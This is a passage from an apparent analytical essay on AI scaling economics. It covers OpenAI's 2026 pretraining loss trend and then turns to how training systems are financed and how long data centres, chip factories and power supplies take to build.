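The other possibility, which matters more for the future, is that AI systems had begun to speed up the research itself. Some evidence for this comes from another company, Anthropic. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR found progress there had roughly doubled since October 2025 and credited AI with most of the gain.

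The timing makes AI help a weak explanation for the start of OpenAI's improvement. If a large run takes three or four months, OpenAI must have begun training the first of the better models by about autumn 2025, using methods its researchers had already tested. For AI help to explain the improvement, it would have had to be major by mid-2025, earlier than METR's date for Anthropic. AI could easily have contributed more to the models that came later in 2026.

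Comparing OpenAI with Anthropic also favours delayed scaling as the explanation. Researchers at both companies use AI, so if that use were the main cause, one would expect similar breaks in their loss curves. But the fall in Anthropic's loss, which Kaplan published in December, has sped up less clearly in 2026. Techkoll reports that METR thinks part of the difference may be that Anthropic's loss had kept falling beforehand. The two companies use different test data, so only the shapes of the curves are comparable.

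Pachocki's own expectations also suggest this. According to *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026), he thinks AI could help bring about a burst of breakthroughs in training algorithms as early as 2027. He would be less likely to place this burst in the future if he thought it had already caused the improvement of early 2026.

OpenAI's next few models should help distinguish between these explanations. If OpenAI has been working through a backlog, improvement should slow once it has used up the old ideas and spare chips. If AI is speeding up research, improvement should continue or accelerate. At the current rate, the loss would fall from 0.76 into Pachocki's range of 0.68 to 0.70 in about five or six months, compared with around three years at the earlier rate. A result in between would be harder to interpret, particularly if OpenAI also trains on a much larger system.

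### A measurement artefact

The break could also come from how OpenAI measured the loss. Toby Ord, who analysed the returns to RL, has raised this concern. Mowshowitz doubts this explanation but notes that OpenAI admits it has little held-out data.

A small test set makes the exact values unreliable, but it affects comparisons less because every model is tested on the same text. Comparisons would be less reliable if newer models had a special advantage on this text. For example, OpenAI may have put more code into its training data, which would lower the loss on a test made of code without improving the model as much elsewhere. If recent models wrote part of the test code, closely related models would also predict it unusually well. OpenAI could check both possibilities by publishing losses on ordinary prose and on code that people wrote before 2022.

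The tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens, is another possible cause. OpenAI switched to a new one with GPT-4o in 2024, and its published figures may not correct for the change. A tokenizer that produces fewer, longer tokens makes each one harder to guess, so the average loss per token rises even if the model is just as good. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, says a similar problem affects comparisons between companies, because Anthropic divides each word into more tokens, which makes its loss per token look lower.

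Suppose the new tokenizer needed 5 percent fewer tokens for the same code. A model as good as GPT-4 would then have a loss of 0.96 instead of 0.91, so an improvement of about 0.05 would be missing from OpenAI's chart. With that correction, the loss falls by roughly 0.037 a year before 2026, and the speed-up shrinks from sevenfold to about fourfold. The switch can therefore make the plateau look flatter than it was, but it can't explain why the loss suddenly started falling in 2026, because OpenAI switched tokenizers almost two years earlier.

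Delayed scaling seems the best explanation on the present evidence. It accounts for both the plateau and the drop, and OpenAI had the chips. AI assistance probably contributed too, especially later in the year, and measurement problems may have exaggerated the contrast. Nobody outside OpenAI can tell how much each factor mattered without knowing how much compute went into the models.

### Why other capability measures show no break

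Neither the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) nor METR's own index, which also combines many tests, shows a break in the trend of OpenAI's scores in early 2026. One might expect a break if the company's base models had suddenly started improving several times faster.

Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and Brian Goodrich of METR proposed a reason in a note of 5 December, which Techkoll summarises. Log-perplexity measures how well a model predicts one token at a time. On most tests, a model can write thousands of tokens before answering, and models differ in how well they use them. A developer can therefore raise test scores by improving the base model or by training it to use those tokens better, and OpenAI has shifted between the two. METR considers such notes unfinished, and they get less review than its reports.

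Among OpenAI's earlier models, GPT-4o and o3 had about the same pretraining loss, but Lorica gives their capability scores as 127 and 149 and attributes much of the gain to RL. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, found something similar in open-weight reasoning models. Among those with the same pretraining loss, ECI scores rose about half as fast as they did for the best open-weight reasoning models overall. The result was similar whether he measured loss on code, web pages or other text, which makes it slightly less worrying that OpenAI measured it only on code.

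The timing of earlier changes also fits. In a late-2026 comment in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), nostalgebraist observed that OpenAI's ECI scores began growing roughly twice as fast in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, whereas Anthropic's sped up by a similar factor only in late 2025. OpenAI's test scores therefore accelerated while its pretraining loss was almost flat.

METR's proposal requires that gains from longer answers slowed at about the time that gains from pretraining sped up, so that test scores kept rising along a straight line in 2026. This may not be a pure coincidence, because the two compete for the same chips and researchers, and RL became expensive just as larger pretraining runs became possible. If the proposal is right, the models' scores when they must answer immediately, without writing out their reasoning, should start rising faster in early 2026. If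 they don't, the fall in loss may have been less important than it looks, or particular to OpenAI's code.

OpenAI's ECI scores show no sign that its progress slowed while its pretraining stood still, or that it jumped when pretraining recovered. For the pace of progress towards human-level AI, this apparent steadiness may matter more than the break in pretraining. A forecaster who looked only at pretraining would have reported that progress stalled in 2025 and surged in 2026.

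### Meta after Llama 4 Behemoth

Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth, also from 2025, is another large model that disappointed, though outsiders know less about it. Epoch AI notes that it used more than three times GPT-4's training compute but didn't clearly outperform rival companies' best models. Three times GPT-4's compute is about 6 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, which would cost over $130 million at $2 per chip-hour and 25 percent utilisation. As with GPT-4.5, experiments before the final run would add to that cost.

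Meta never released Behemoth and used it only to train smaller models. It then spent roughly $15 billion on the Scale AI deal, over a hundred times the estimated cost of Behemoth's training run. By the end of 2025, its new laboratory had about 30 times the computing capacity of the chips that trained Behemoth.

OpenAI and Meta both responded to a disappointing model by increasing their total compute. OpenAI changed its method, while Meta also changed the people in charge. Meta's case is harder to learn from because there is no series of losses like OpenAI's. Without one, we can't tell whether Behemoth was a poor base model or, like GPT-4.5, a good one that needed different training afterwards.

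### How far the two cases generalise

OpenAI's experience is a reason for forecasters not to treat a halt in one kind of scaling as a halt in progress. A developer can scale several inputs, and after a disappointment it will tend to choose whichever currently offers the best return. The neglected input becomes attractive again once the alternative has become expensive and more chips are available. OpenAI's pause in scaling up pretraining lasted until early 2026 at the latest, which would be very short for a slowdown caused by reaching a spending ceiling.

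But OpenAI was lucky in its timing. Reasoning models had appeared about five months before GPT-4.5, so a much cheaper way to make progress was already available when GPT-4.5 disappointed. If GPT-4.5 had come out two years earlier, OpenAI might have had no better choice than to train an even larger model or wait for a new idea. Neither case is evidence of how often such alternatives turn up.

Meta could pay for new attempts from its advertising business, and OpenAI's investors kept funding its growth, so money was not what limited either company. A developer with less patient backers might have had to give up its chips in 2025, and its stored-up ideas would then have been of little use. Studying only companies that could afford to continue makes recovery look more certain than it is.

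The failures also cost little by current standards. Even if GPT-4.5's final run cost $500 million, that was less than 6 percent of what OpenAI was expected to spend on R&D compute in 2025, so the company could make the mistake and still double its efforts elsewhere. Nesov projects that a leading training system would cost $140 billion in 2028 if spending keeps growing. Few backers could treat a disappointment on that scale as one experiment among many, even if the chips remained useful.

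## Who pays for the next training system

Customers, investors, lenders, or a cloud company that builds the system and rents it out can pay for a larger training system. In the long run, nearly all the money has to come from customers, because everyone else expects a return. How fast a developer can keep growing therefore depends on how much it makes from each generation of models and how much the next one costs.

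### The self-financing condition

Let C be the full cost of developing one generation of models, including the experiments behind it. Over its commercial life the generation earns m times that cost, after the expense of serving users. The next generation costs k times as much as this one. If the developer reinvests everything it earns, outsiders have to supply

outside money = (k − m) × C

With k = 5, m = 3 and a first cost of $1 billion, the sums grow like this:

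| Generation | Cost | Earnings | Cost of the next | Outside money needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1 billion | $3 billion | $5 billion | $2 billion |
| 2 | $5 billion | $15 billion | $25 billion | $10 billion |
| 3 | $25 billion | $75 billion | $125 billion | $50 billion |

Although each generation earns three times its cost, the developer needs five times as much outside money for each generation as for the one before. If investors refuse to supply the $50 billion needed for the fourth generation, it can cost only $75 billion instead of $125 billion. Without outside money, costs can then grow by a factor of at most m per generation (three in this example), and by less if the owners want dividends.

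If a generation lasts two years, k = 5 means that spending grows 2.24-fold a year, close to Nesov's 2.35. With m = 3, customers alone can support growth of 1.73-fold a year. If hardware also improves 1.4-fold a year, compute growth would fall from about 3.1-fold to 2.4-fold a year when outsiders stop paying. A fixed spending ceiling slows growth much more. Spending stops growing only when m falls to 1, and below 1 the next system must have a smaller budget than the last.

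But m is unlikely to stay constant. A developer eventually runs out of new customers, and a successor that costs three times as much may improve less than one that costs five times as much, and so sell less well.

### Amodei's account of profitable models

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in a 2025 interview on the podcast Cheeky Pint that a developer can lose more money every year even though each of its models is profitable. In what he called a cartoonish example, a company spends $100 million on a model in 2023 and earns $200 million from it in 2024. It also spends $1 billion on a second model in 2024 and earns $2 billion from it in 2025. That year it spends $10 billion on a third. Its annual losses are $100 million, $800 million and $8 billion, although each of the first two models earned twice what it cost. With k = 10 and m = 2, the formula gives the last two losses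 exactly.

Amodei expected this growth to end in one of two ways. Models may become too expensive to enlarge, leaving a large and very profitable business. Or they may stop improving, in which case the company has wasted its last investment and returns to its earlier size. In his example, if the $10 billion model earned nothing, the company would have lost $8.9 billion overall, because the first two models made a combined profit of only $1.1 billion.

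In *AI Models as Standalone P&Ls*, Dubach doubts that a developer could ever stop training new models and collect the profits, because open-source rivals would catch up and offer the same capability for much less. If a company has to keep training new models to retain its customers, the cost of the next model is part of the cost of selling the current one.

Whether a model makes a profit also depends on which costs are counted. If Amodei's $100 million covered only the final training run, and that run was a tenth of R&D compute spending, as at OpenAI in 2024, then the model cost $1 billion, and $200 million of revenue would leave a loss of $800 million.

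Anthropic's filings for its stock-market listing show that it had revenue of $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026 and spent $2.4 billion on serving customers, according to Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*. That leaves $13.9 billion, or 85 percent, the margin that Palazzolo cites against skeptics in *Why Anthropic's 85% Margin Is a Reality Check for Skeptics*. Epoch AI had estimated that Anthropic spent about $7 billion in 2025 on everything except serving users. The estimate is probably low, since Almazora (2026), in *Anthropic's landmark IPO filing shows 12-fold revenue jump, $518B compute bill*, reports an operating loss of more than $8 billion for that year. Even if the true figure was twice the estimate, the money left from six months of sales after serving costs would roughly cover it.

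Anthropic's spending on R&D compute rose to $9.7 billion in the half-year, 4.7 times the estimated 2025 rate, and customers paid for nearly all of it. Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* that the operating loss for the period was only $693 million. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the company had raised $141 billion and still held $131 billion.

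The accounting objection therefore looks weak for Anthropic in 2026. Dubach's objection is harder to dismiss, because Anthropic has never stopped training and nobody knows how long its revenue would last if it stopped.

### Why a modest system can pay for its successor

Customers pay for useful work, and an AI can do a lot of it while still lacking abilities that human-level AI would need. Suppose 100 million people pay $50 a month for a good but limited assistant. They would bring in $60 billion a year, or $51 billion after serving costs at Anthropic's margin. The $140 billion system that Nesov projected for 2028 would cost about $31 billion a year, if the ratio of annual cost to price is the same as at a typical one-gigawatt site. That income could cover the system and leave $20 billion for staff and other research.

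Revenue can also rise for years without better models. Amodei thinks large companies use only a fraction of what existing systems can do, because they take a long time to change how they work. Programmers adopted AI quickly, and he expects other professions to follow more slowly.

A developer that can afford to build a successor may still lack a commercial reason to do so. MacCarthy and Klaus (2026) argue in *The Coming Data Center Slowdown Might be Good for AI Developers* that existing models are good enough for almost all normal business uses. Their evidence is that spending on Fable 5, Anthropic's largest and most expensive model, levelled off at about 11 percent of revenue from the company's tools. Amodei had assumed, by contrast, that a drug company would pay about ten times as much for a model at the level of a smart PhD student as for one at the level of a smart undergraduate.

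The Fable figure is only weak evidence against him. Mowshowitz notes that Fable had problems with data retention, which may have put off some customers regardless of its abilities. Still, if most buyers are content with cheaper models, m will fall on the expensive ones, even if the company as a whole has plenty of money.

### Revenue and commitments at Anthropic and OpenAI

Forecasts from 2025 badly underestimated how much modest systems would earn. *Trends in Economic Inputs to AI* (Heninger and Kidd, 2025) collected developers' projections, including Anthropic's for 2027, which had a base case of $12 billion in revenue and an upper estimate of $34.5 billion. The company took in $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026, according to AP's *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026).

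In the third quarter, revenue rose to $17.0 billion from $11.6 billion, but an operating profit of $974 million turned into a loss of $567 million. According to the filing, which Rijo quotes, the loss came mainly from $5.0 billion of compute rented at short notice, plus a $2.0 billion non-cash charge for matching employees' donations to charity. *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that quarterly growth slowed from 144 to 47 percent and that price cuts and discounts reduced revenue by about $600 million.

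The loss itself is small. Slower growth would matter much more, because of what Anthropic has promised to pay:

| Anthropic | Amount |
|---|---|
| Third-quarter revenue, as a yearly rate | $68 billion |
| Cash, short-term investments and available credit, end of September | $146.6 billion |
| Commitments due within 12 months | $70 billion |
| All commitments | $895.4 billion |
| Revenue that customers had promised by contract, end of June | $10.8 billion |

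The commitments run over roughly two decades, and nearly all are for compute and infrastructure. But about 80 percent of first-half revenue came from businesses that pay by use. Kahn notes that many of these customers can cut back or leave with little or no notice, which is why Anthropic now offers discounts for multi-year contracts.

Williams (2026), in *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong*, calculates that Anthropic needs annual revenue in the hundreds of billions of dollars to recoup its commitments. Revenue would reach a yearly rate of about $317 billion within twelve months if it kept growing by 47 percent a quarter, but only $100 billion if it grew by 10 percent a quarter. Apollo's *Slowing Token Spend Shows Compute Demand Isn’t Unlimited* suggests that customers may want unlimited compute only when it is effectively free.

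OpenAI has depended far more on outside money. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by Cape Fear Advisors, draws on audited accounts that reached the press and puts OpenAI's 2025 revenue at $13.07 billion and its costs at $34 billion. Revenue therefore covered less than 40 percent of costs. Fortune reports that OpenAI had also signed infrastructure deals worth more than $1 trillion, and cites projections that Anthropic would break even in 2028, two years before OpenAI. But Anthropic made its first operating profit in the second quarter of 2026, so such projections deserve little weight in either direction.

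### One large commitment or two stages

The usual rule, to invest when the expected return is greater than the cost, fails when the outcome is uncertain and the investor can wait but can't undo the spending. The economists Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck showed why in *Investment Under Uncertainty* (1994). Investing now gives up the option of deciding later with better information, so the expected return has to cover the value of that option as well as the cost.

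Suppose a developer is considering a $100 billion training system. There is a 30 percent chance that its training method works at that scale, which would make the system worth $220 billion. Otherwise, the developer can only use the chips for ordinary work, and the system is worth $30 billion. The expected profit from building it all at once is

0.3 × 220 + 0.7 × 30 − 100 = −$13 billion

so nobody should fund it.

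Now let the developer spend $20 billion on a first stage that reveals whether the method works. If it does, the rest costs $90 billion, which is $10 billion more in total because building in two stages is less efficient. If it doesn't, the developer stops and recovers $6 billion. The expected profit becomes

0.3 × (220 − 110) − 0.7 × (20 − 6) = $23.2 billion

The chance and value of success are the same as before. Staging makes the project worthwhile because a failure would lose $14 billion instead of $70 billion. The single large system needs a 37 percent chance of success to break even, while the staged one needs only 11 percent. Building everything at once is better only if the chance of success is above 85 percent.

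The expected profit depends on how reliably the first stage shows whether the system is worth completing. If the first stage is right only 80 percent of the time, the expected profit falls to $6.5 billion, because the developer sometimes completes a bad system or abandons a good one. Even the staged project loses money if a rival succeeds first and success is worth less than about $143 billion. Slow construction makes this more likely by lengthening the wait between stages.

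Flexible capacity is expensive in practice too. Anthropic says in its filing that short-term compute costs "significantly more" than capacity under multi-year contracts. In February, Fortune (2026) contrasted Amodei's cautious spending with that of the big cloud companies, and reported his view that even a slight miscalculation could ruin Anthropic. By November the company had nearly $900 billion of commitments, though it can cancel about $189 billion of the agreements that Tully examined.

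Competition helps explain why companies commit so early. MacCarthy and Klaus describe a prisoner's dilemma in which each developer spends enormous sums for fear that the other will pull ahead, though both would be better off spending less. A developer that reduces k alone may lose customers and see m fall as well, but if all developers slow down together, none loses customers to a better-funded rival. Hsiao (2026) therefore sees a coordinated slowdown as possible financial relief in *AI slowdown calls expose the financial strain of the frontier race*, but notes that public evidence does not establish that cost motivated recent calls for one.

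### What happens when the outside money is debt

When a developer rents its capacity, the cloud company that owns the buildings takes on much of the risk, and often borrows to do it. IEEE ComSoc's *Gartner* (2025) cites JP Morgan's estimate that AI companies could borrow as much as $7 trillion. Meta raised $27 billion through a bond that stayed off its balance sheet, and paid about one percentage point more in interest, or roughly $270 million a year, to keep it there.

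Past spending directly limits future spending if it was funded with loans, but not if it was funded by selling shares. In the example with k = 5 and m = 3, outsiders supplied $62 billion over three rounds. Suppose the fourth generation disappoints and earns only $75 billion, the same as the third. If the outsiders bought shares, the developer can put all $75 billion into its next system. If they made loans at 8 percent that are now due, repaying them with two years' interest takes about $72 billion and leaves $3 billion. The sunk cost is the same in both cases, but the indebted developer can hardly try again unless someone refinances its debt.

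Lenders have begun to worry about this. The Stack reports that in July 2026 the rating agency S&P downgraded Oracle, which builds data centres for OpenAI, to one step above junk. S&P admitted that it had repeatedly underestimated Oracle's upfront costs and leases. It also warned that demand could reverse if the leading developers could no longer raise outside money.

### Gartner's revenue gap and the November fall in share prices

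Gartner (2026), a research firm, calculates that data-centre owners need cumulative revenue of $8.5 trillion through 2030 to cover their announced capital spending and financing costs and earn a 12 percent return. It expects them to get at most $3.6 trillion, which leaves a gap of $4.9 trillion. Hong (2026), in *The AI boom is nearly $5 trillion short of paying for itself*, puts the spending behind these figures at nearly $1 trillion in 2026 and another $6 trillion from 2027 to 2030. Gartner thinks the owners may have to write off more than $3.5 trillion of it by the end of 2030 if spending continues at its current pace.

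Timing explains part of this gap. A data centre that opens at the start of 2029 has only two years to earn before Gartner's count ends, though the building may last for twenty. Gartner thinks the 12 percent return could arrive at the end of 2032, at the earliest. But old chips lose value quickly, so late revenue has to come from outdated equipment. If Gartner is right, the owners will take in less than half of what they spend by 2030, and will have to cover the difference with money from lenders, shareholders and their other businesses. Amazon, Microsoft and Alphabet have other businesses to draw on, but smaller companies that only rent out AI chips, known as neoclouds, would have to rely on lenders and shareholders.

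Share prices fell sharply in early November 2026, wiping out about $3 trillion. Some commentators blamed the American midterm elections, in which opponents of data centres did well and voters rejected 40 of 41 local data centre proposals. MacCarthy and Klaus blame overinvestment instead. They point out that CoreWeave, a neocloud, had lost 17 percent of its value in October, soon after Gartner published its estimate. That timing supports their explanation, but the crash came right after the vote, so fear of regulation probably contributed.

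After the fall, Anthropic could still raise money, but at a higher cost. The valuation it hoped for in its listing dropped from $2 trillion to between $1.3 trillion and $1.5 trillion. At $1.4 trillion, raising $100 billion means selling about 7 percent of the company instead of 5 percent. A neocloud that depends on borrowed money can withstand much less bad news.

### The spending ceiling as a share of world output

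The growth of investment must slow down, but extrapolating it doesn't show when. Heninger and Kidd found that the capital OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI had received was growing by factors of 2.2 to 3.5 a year. On those trends, by July 2027 the three would have received over 60 percent as much as all US venture capital, by 2030 more than all sovereign wealth funds hold, and by 2033 more than the world's total wealth. Anthropic has since raised money slightly faster than its trend. But Heninger and Kidd assumed that companies spend most of the capital they receive, and Anthropic had most of its capital in the bank, so capital raised is a poor guide to how much developers need.

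The nearly $1 trillion of AI spending in 2026 is about 0.9 percent of world output, which Heninger and Kidd put at $111 trillion a year. Gartner expects AI spending of close to $2 trillion in 2030.

Earlier booms show how much higher AI spending might go as a share of output. At the peak of the railway mania in 1847, railway construction took about 7 percent of British output. American telecoms companies spent a little over 1 percent of US output at their peak in 2000. If two thirds of this year's AI spending is in the United States, that portion equals 2 percent of US output, already more than telecoms reached but well below the railways.

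The railway boom also shows that spending can outlast investors' enthusiasm. British railway shares peaked in 1845, but construction didn't peak until 1847 because investors had bought shares in instalments and the companies could demand the rest. Non-cancellable compute contracts could similarly sustain spending today, provided the companies that signed them can still pay.

A single training system gets only part of the total. Stargate Abilene's projected cost of $31.2 billion is about 3 percent of this year's AI spending. The ceiling for one system then depends on two shares, with world output held at $111 trillion:

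| AI investment as a share of world output | Largest system gets 3% of a year's investment | 10% | 25% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $33 billion | $110 billion | $280 billion |
| 2% | $67 billion | $220 billion | $560 billion |
| 5% | $170 billion | $560 billion | $1.4 trillion |

A system costing about $220 billion seems a reasonable guess for 2030 if AI is still well short of human level. That would require total spending slightly above Gartner's forecast, with one system taking about the same share of new investment as OpenAI, the largest user, had of the world's compute at the end of 2025. The bottom row would require a worldwide boom nearly as intense as Britain's railway boom. Nesov's $140 billion system for 2028 is well within the table's range. The $770 billion system for 2030 would need 35 percent of a year's investment even in the middle row.

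Governments could raise the limit on spending. Carey's limit for the US government, 1 percent of GDP, is now $326 billion, based on figures in Software Strategies Blog. One percent of the United Arab Emirates' GDP is only $6.6 billion, little more than a quarter of what Abilene has already cost, so few countries could pay for a leading system alone. In GATE, an economic model of AI automation, the optimal investment is far larger than any of these amounts, but that result depends on the assumption that the investment will eventually automate most work.

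In the earlier example of a $50 billion system, raising the ceiling from $100 billion to $220 billion shortens the wait for human-level AI only slightly, from 25.3 years to 23.0 if algorithms don't improve, and from 5.9 years to 5.4 if their efficiency triples every year.

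## How long the next expansion takes to build

Even if backers will pay for a $220 billion training system, a developer can't use it until someone has made the chips, built the buildings and arranged the power. A training system's lead time is the time from the decision to build it until a model trained on it is in use.

In 2025 Epoch AI estimated how the lead time grows with the amount a developer invests in compute:

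| What the developer has to wait for | Investment in compute | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Renting chips | Under $30 million | Almost none |
| Buying chips | $30 million to $1 billion | About half a year |
| A new data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| A very large data centre with its own power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| A major upgrade of a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| A new leading-edge chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

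Cloud customers can reserve hundreds of chips a few days or even hours ahead. Buying tens of thousands takes longer. Meta needed six months to add 10,000 A100s to a research cluster. At the top of the table, the developer needs more chips than existing factories can make. Upgrading a factory takes about two years because the manufacturing equipment, mostly from the Dutch company ASML, takes 12 to 18 months to arrive. The factory then has to install it and get it working well. A new factory also needs permits and a building.

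As spending rises from $30 million to $300 billion, or four tenfold increases, the lead time grows from almost nothing to four or five years. Epoch AI's best guess is therefore that each tenfold increase in compute adds about a year. This estimate is rough. Epoch AI allows two to three years for a large power plant, although the largest American plants have taken two to six, and at the end of the same article it gives a figure of 8 months per tenfold increase instead of a year.

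### The trillion-dollar cluster

By Epoch AI's estimate, OpenAI had over $15 billion worth of compute in 2025, and this was growing 2.2-fold a year. At that pace, OpenAI would have a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030. Longer lead times would delay it to around 2035. ("Cluster" is a loose word here, since the $15 billion covers the company's whole compute stock and not a single site.)

Growing from $15 billion to $1 trillion takes only 1.8 tenfold increases, so it may seem odd that the delay is five years and not 1.8. The reason is that the delays accumulate when each expansion has to wait for the one before. At 2.2-fold a year, reaching $1 trillion takes 5.3 yearly rounds of growth. The extra lead time rises from nothing in the first round to 1.8 years in the last, an average of 0.9 years, and

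5.3 × 0.9 ≈ 4.9 years

If each tenfold increase adds 8 months of lead time instead of a year, the same calculation gives a delay of 3.2 years. If it adds 4 months, which Epoch AI also considers plausible, the delay is 1.6 years. The delay also shrinks if companies start each expansion before finishing the previous one. In the extreme case, only the last expansion's extra lead time adds to the delay, and the cluster arrives 1.8 years late.

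### How slow construction delays the next commitment

Epoch AI expects the expansions to happen one after another because investors want to see what one system earns before they pay for a much larger one. A larger system takes longer to build, so evidence about its returns arrives later, which delays the decision to fund its successor.

In the earlier example, a developer's costs rise fivefold with each two-year generation, so its spending grows 2.24-fold a year. If the developer has to wait three years for results, growth falls to 1.71-fold a year, and if it has to wait four, to 1.5-fold. With four-year generations, it could keep up the old pace only by making each system 25 times as expensive as the last. Investors fund developers in stages to avoid that kind of bet.

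Epoch AI itself raises the objection that investors may not need to wait for a model's revenue. They might be able to use better benchmarks, or scaling laws for economic productivity, to estimate earlier what a larger system would be worth. Developers can already use scaling laws to predict pretraining loss, but OpenAI's experience with GPT-4.5 shows that those predictions can be a poor guide to sales.

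Companies have also committed without the evidence. Meta was building Hyperion, its next giant site, long before it finished Prometheus, its current largest. Anthropic's commitments are about 13 times its yearly revenue. The loop describes the cautious investors in Epoch AI's argument better than the people who financed the 2025 and 2026 expansion. The loop could matter more if November's fall in share prices makes backers cautious too.

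### Colossus and other fast projects

The best-known counterexample to long lead times is Colossus, the data centre that xAI (now part of SpaceX) opened in Memphis in 2024 with 100,000 H100s. Fortune (2024) quotes Elon Musk as writing, "From start to finish, it was done in 122 days." Epoch AI says a project of that size typically takes one to two years.

xAI saved time by converting an existing factory. According to Bisnow's *Musk's xAI Building Massive Memphis Data Center Hub At Record Speed*, the factory had belonged to the appliance maker Electrolux, which had closed it. xAI's second site, Colossus 2, also started quickly, reaching 200 megawatts in six months. Oracle, Crusoe and OpenAI took around 15 months to build other large training clusters.

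Bisnow added that Colossus 2 could reach a gigawatt only three months after that, but it didn't. In Epoch AI's records, the site had the same computing capacity in January 2026 as in October 2025, and twice as much by April. In November 2026 its computing hardware could draw about 946 megawatts, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026). xAI got a site started much faster than its rivals did, but it could not keep expanding at that speed.

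Ordinary projects have matched the shorter end of Epoch AI's estimates. Epoch AI (2025) found that companies can build gigawatt-scale data centres in two years or less. GlobeSt's *A new map tracks the race to build massive AI data centers* (2026) gives the range in Epoch AI's data as just over one year to 3.6 years. In its article on lead times, Epoch AI expected Hyperion in late 2029 or 2030, but its November 2026 ranking gives a completion date of 2028.

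These times understate the lead time investors face. Epoch AI starts counting when workers clear the land or begin construction, so the times leave out the search for a site, the early permits and the financing. They also leave out training and testing a model afterward. If those steps add a year in total, which is only a guess, a two-year construction project has a lead time of three years.

Epoch AI also mentions that a company could save time by applying for permits before it has the money, or a government could pay for speed, as the US did with the Manhattan Project. AI might eventually help by designing projects and controlling construction robots. Epoch AI doubts that these measures would prevent a slowdown, though it admits there is little evidence on how much time extra money can save.

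### Chip factories and packaging in 2026

Epoch AI's table is about right for new chip factories. SemiWiki reports that TSMC's chief executive, C. C. Wei, said in 2026 that a factory takes two to three years to build and another one to two to reach full production, with "no shortcuts". The total is three to five years.

It is less clear when AI developers will need the extra factories. At Nesov's full cost of $55,000 per Blackwell chip, $300 billion buys about 5.5 million chips, so Epoch AI's estimate that such an investment might require tens or hundreds of millions seems too high. But 5.5 million Blackwell chips would be as fast as 14 million H100s, which is most of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. A developer that wanted them all within a year or two would still need new factories.

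A developer doesn't have to wait the full three to five years if the chipmaker has already started building. According to *台积电法说会* (张, 2026), a Chinese report on TSMC's quarterly results, the company had nearly 25 construction projects under way in October 2026. Its second Arizona factory should begin production in the third quarter of 2027, earlier than planned, and another in Taiwan should follow in the first half of 2028. TSMC expects to invest $60 billion to $64 billion in 2026, about 50% more than in 2025.

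A chipmaker that builds before it has orders takes on the risk that its new factories will sit idle if demand disappoints. Chipmakers are therefore cautious about how far ahead they build. When OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, tried to raise $7 trillion for AI infrastructure in early 2024, chipmakers were as incredulous as investors.

Chen (2026) reports in *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight* that TSMC's most advanced chips were still in short supply in September, as was its CoWoS packaging, which joins processors and fast memory into one unit. Nvidia and Apple take most of the capacity, although Amazon has recently secured more for its own AI chips. The memory comes from other companies, mainly SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, so a shortage at their factories can delay finished AI chips even when TSMC has spare capacity.

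### Power and grid connections

Getting power could take longer than anything in Epoch AI's table. *Why some data centers wait years for electricity* (Mercer, 2026) reports that a data centre takes one to three years to build, but the grid infrastructure to supply it may take five to 15. If every large site had to wait for new transmission lines, an estimate of two to three years would be far too optimistic.

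Many of the largest sites avoid the wait for power. Some developers generate their own electricity, and others use power stations that had closed, such as the nuclear plant at Three Mile Island, which is due to reopen to supply AI data centres. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the largest projects go from empty land to operation in under two years. However, these projects have the richest backers and probably get scarce equipment first.

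The wider industry is having more trouble. In July, Patrizio (2026) reported in *Up to 50% of data center capacity slated for 2026* that as much as half of the capacity due that year could be late. Martucci (2026) notes in *The data center boom continues apace, but projects face mounting obstacles* that by September, Goldman Sachs expected only 50 to 60 percent of planned capacity to come online as intended. Martucci blames local opposition and shortages of skilled workers and equipment, and finds that even the big technology companies' projects are at risk.

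Epoch AI's *Trends in AI supercomputers* projects that, if past trends continue, the leading AI supercomputer of 2030 will need 9 gigawatts of power and cost hundreds of billions of dollars. The biggest site now under construction, Microsoft's Fairwater Wisconsin, should have about 2.3 gigawatts in the second quarter of 2028. If that capacity then doubled every year, it would reach 9 gigawatts by mid-2030. But if a grid connection takes five years, work on it would have to be in progress already, so a site of that size probably needs to generate most of its own power.

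### The largest data centre since 2024

Up to mid-2026, there was no sign that growth in the size of the largest data centre was slowing, which suggests that longer lead times were not yet holding developers back. Since August 2024, the computing capacity of the largest site has grown about 3.3-fold a year, doubling every seven months. Power at the largest site has doubled only every ten months, because newer chips do more computation per watt. *Global AI compute capacity doubles every seven months* (2026) reports that the world's total AI compute has grown at the same rate as the largest site's capacity since 2022.

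Growth in the size of the largest site is now likely to pause. In June 2026 Epoch AI projected that no site would be meaningfully larger than Colossus 2, which has the equivalent of 1.1 million H100s, until the second half of 2027. A Google site would then reach 2 million, another in Cedar Rapids 3.5 million, and Hyperion 3.7 million at the start of 2028. Growing from 1.1 million to 3.7 million in 18 months is about 2.2-fold a year, which would leave the largest site short of the trendline's roughly 5 million, although Epoch AI describes this as a return to the trend.

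This is the direction Epoch AI's argument predicts, but it is weak evidence because the record depends on a few sites and each capacity estimate could easily be 30 percent too high or too low. Developers can also link several sites for one training run, though so far they have done this only below the largest scale. If the projects due in late 2027 slip by six months or more, the case for a slowdown will be much stronger.

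### How long a training run should last

Once a system is ready, the developer has to decide how long to train on it. A longer run does more computation, but to finish by the same date it has to start earlier, with older chips and algorithms and perhaps a smaller budget. *The longest training run* (Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2022) works out the run length that best balances these effects.

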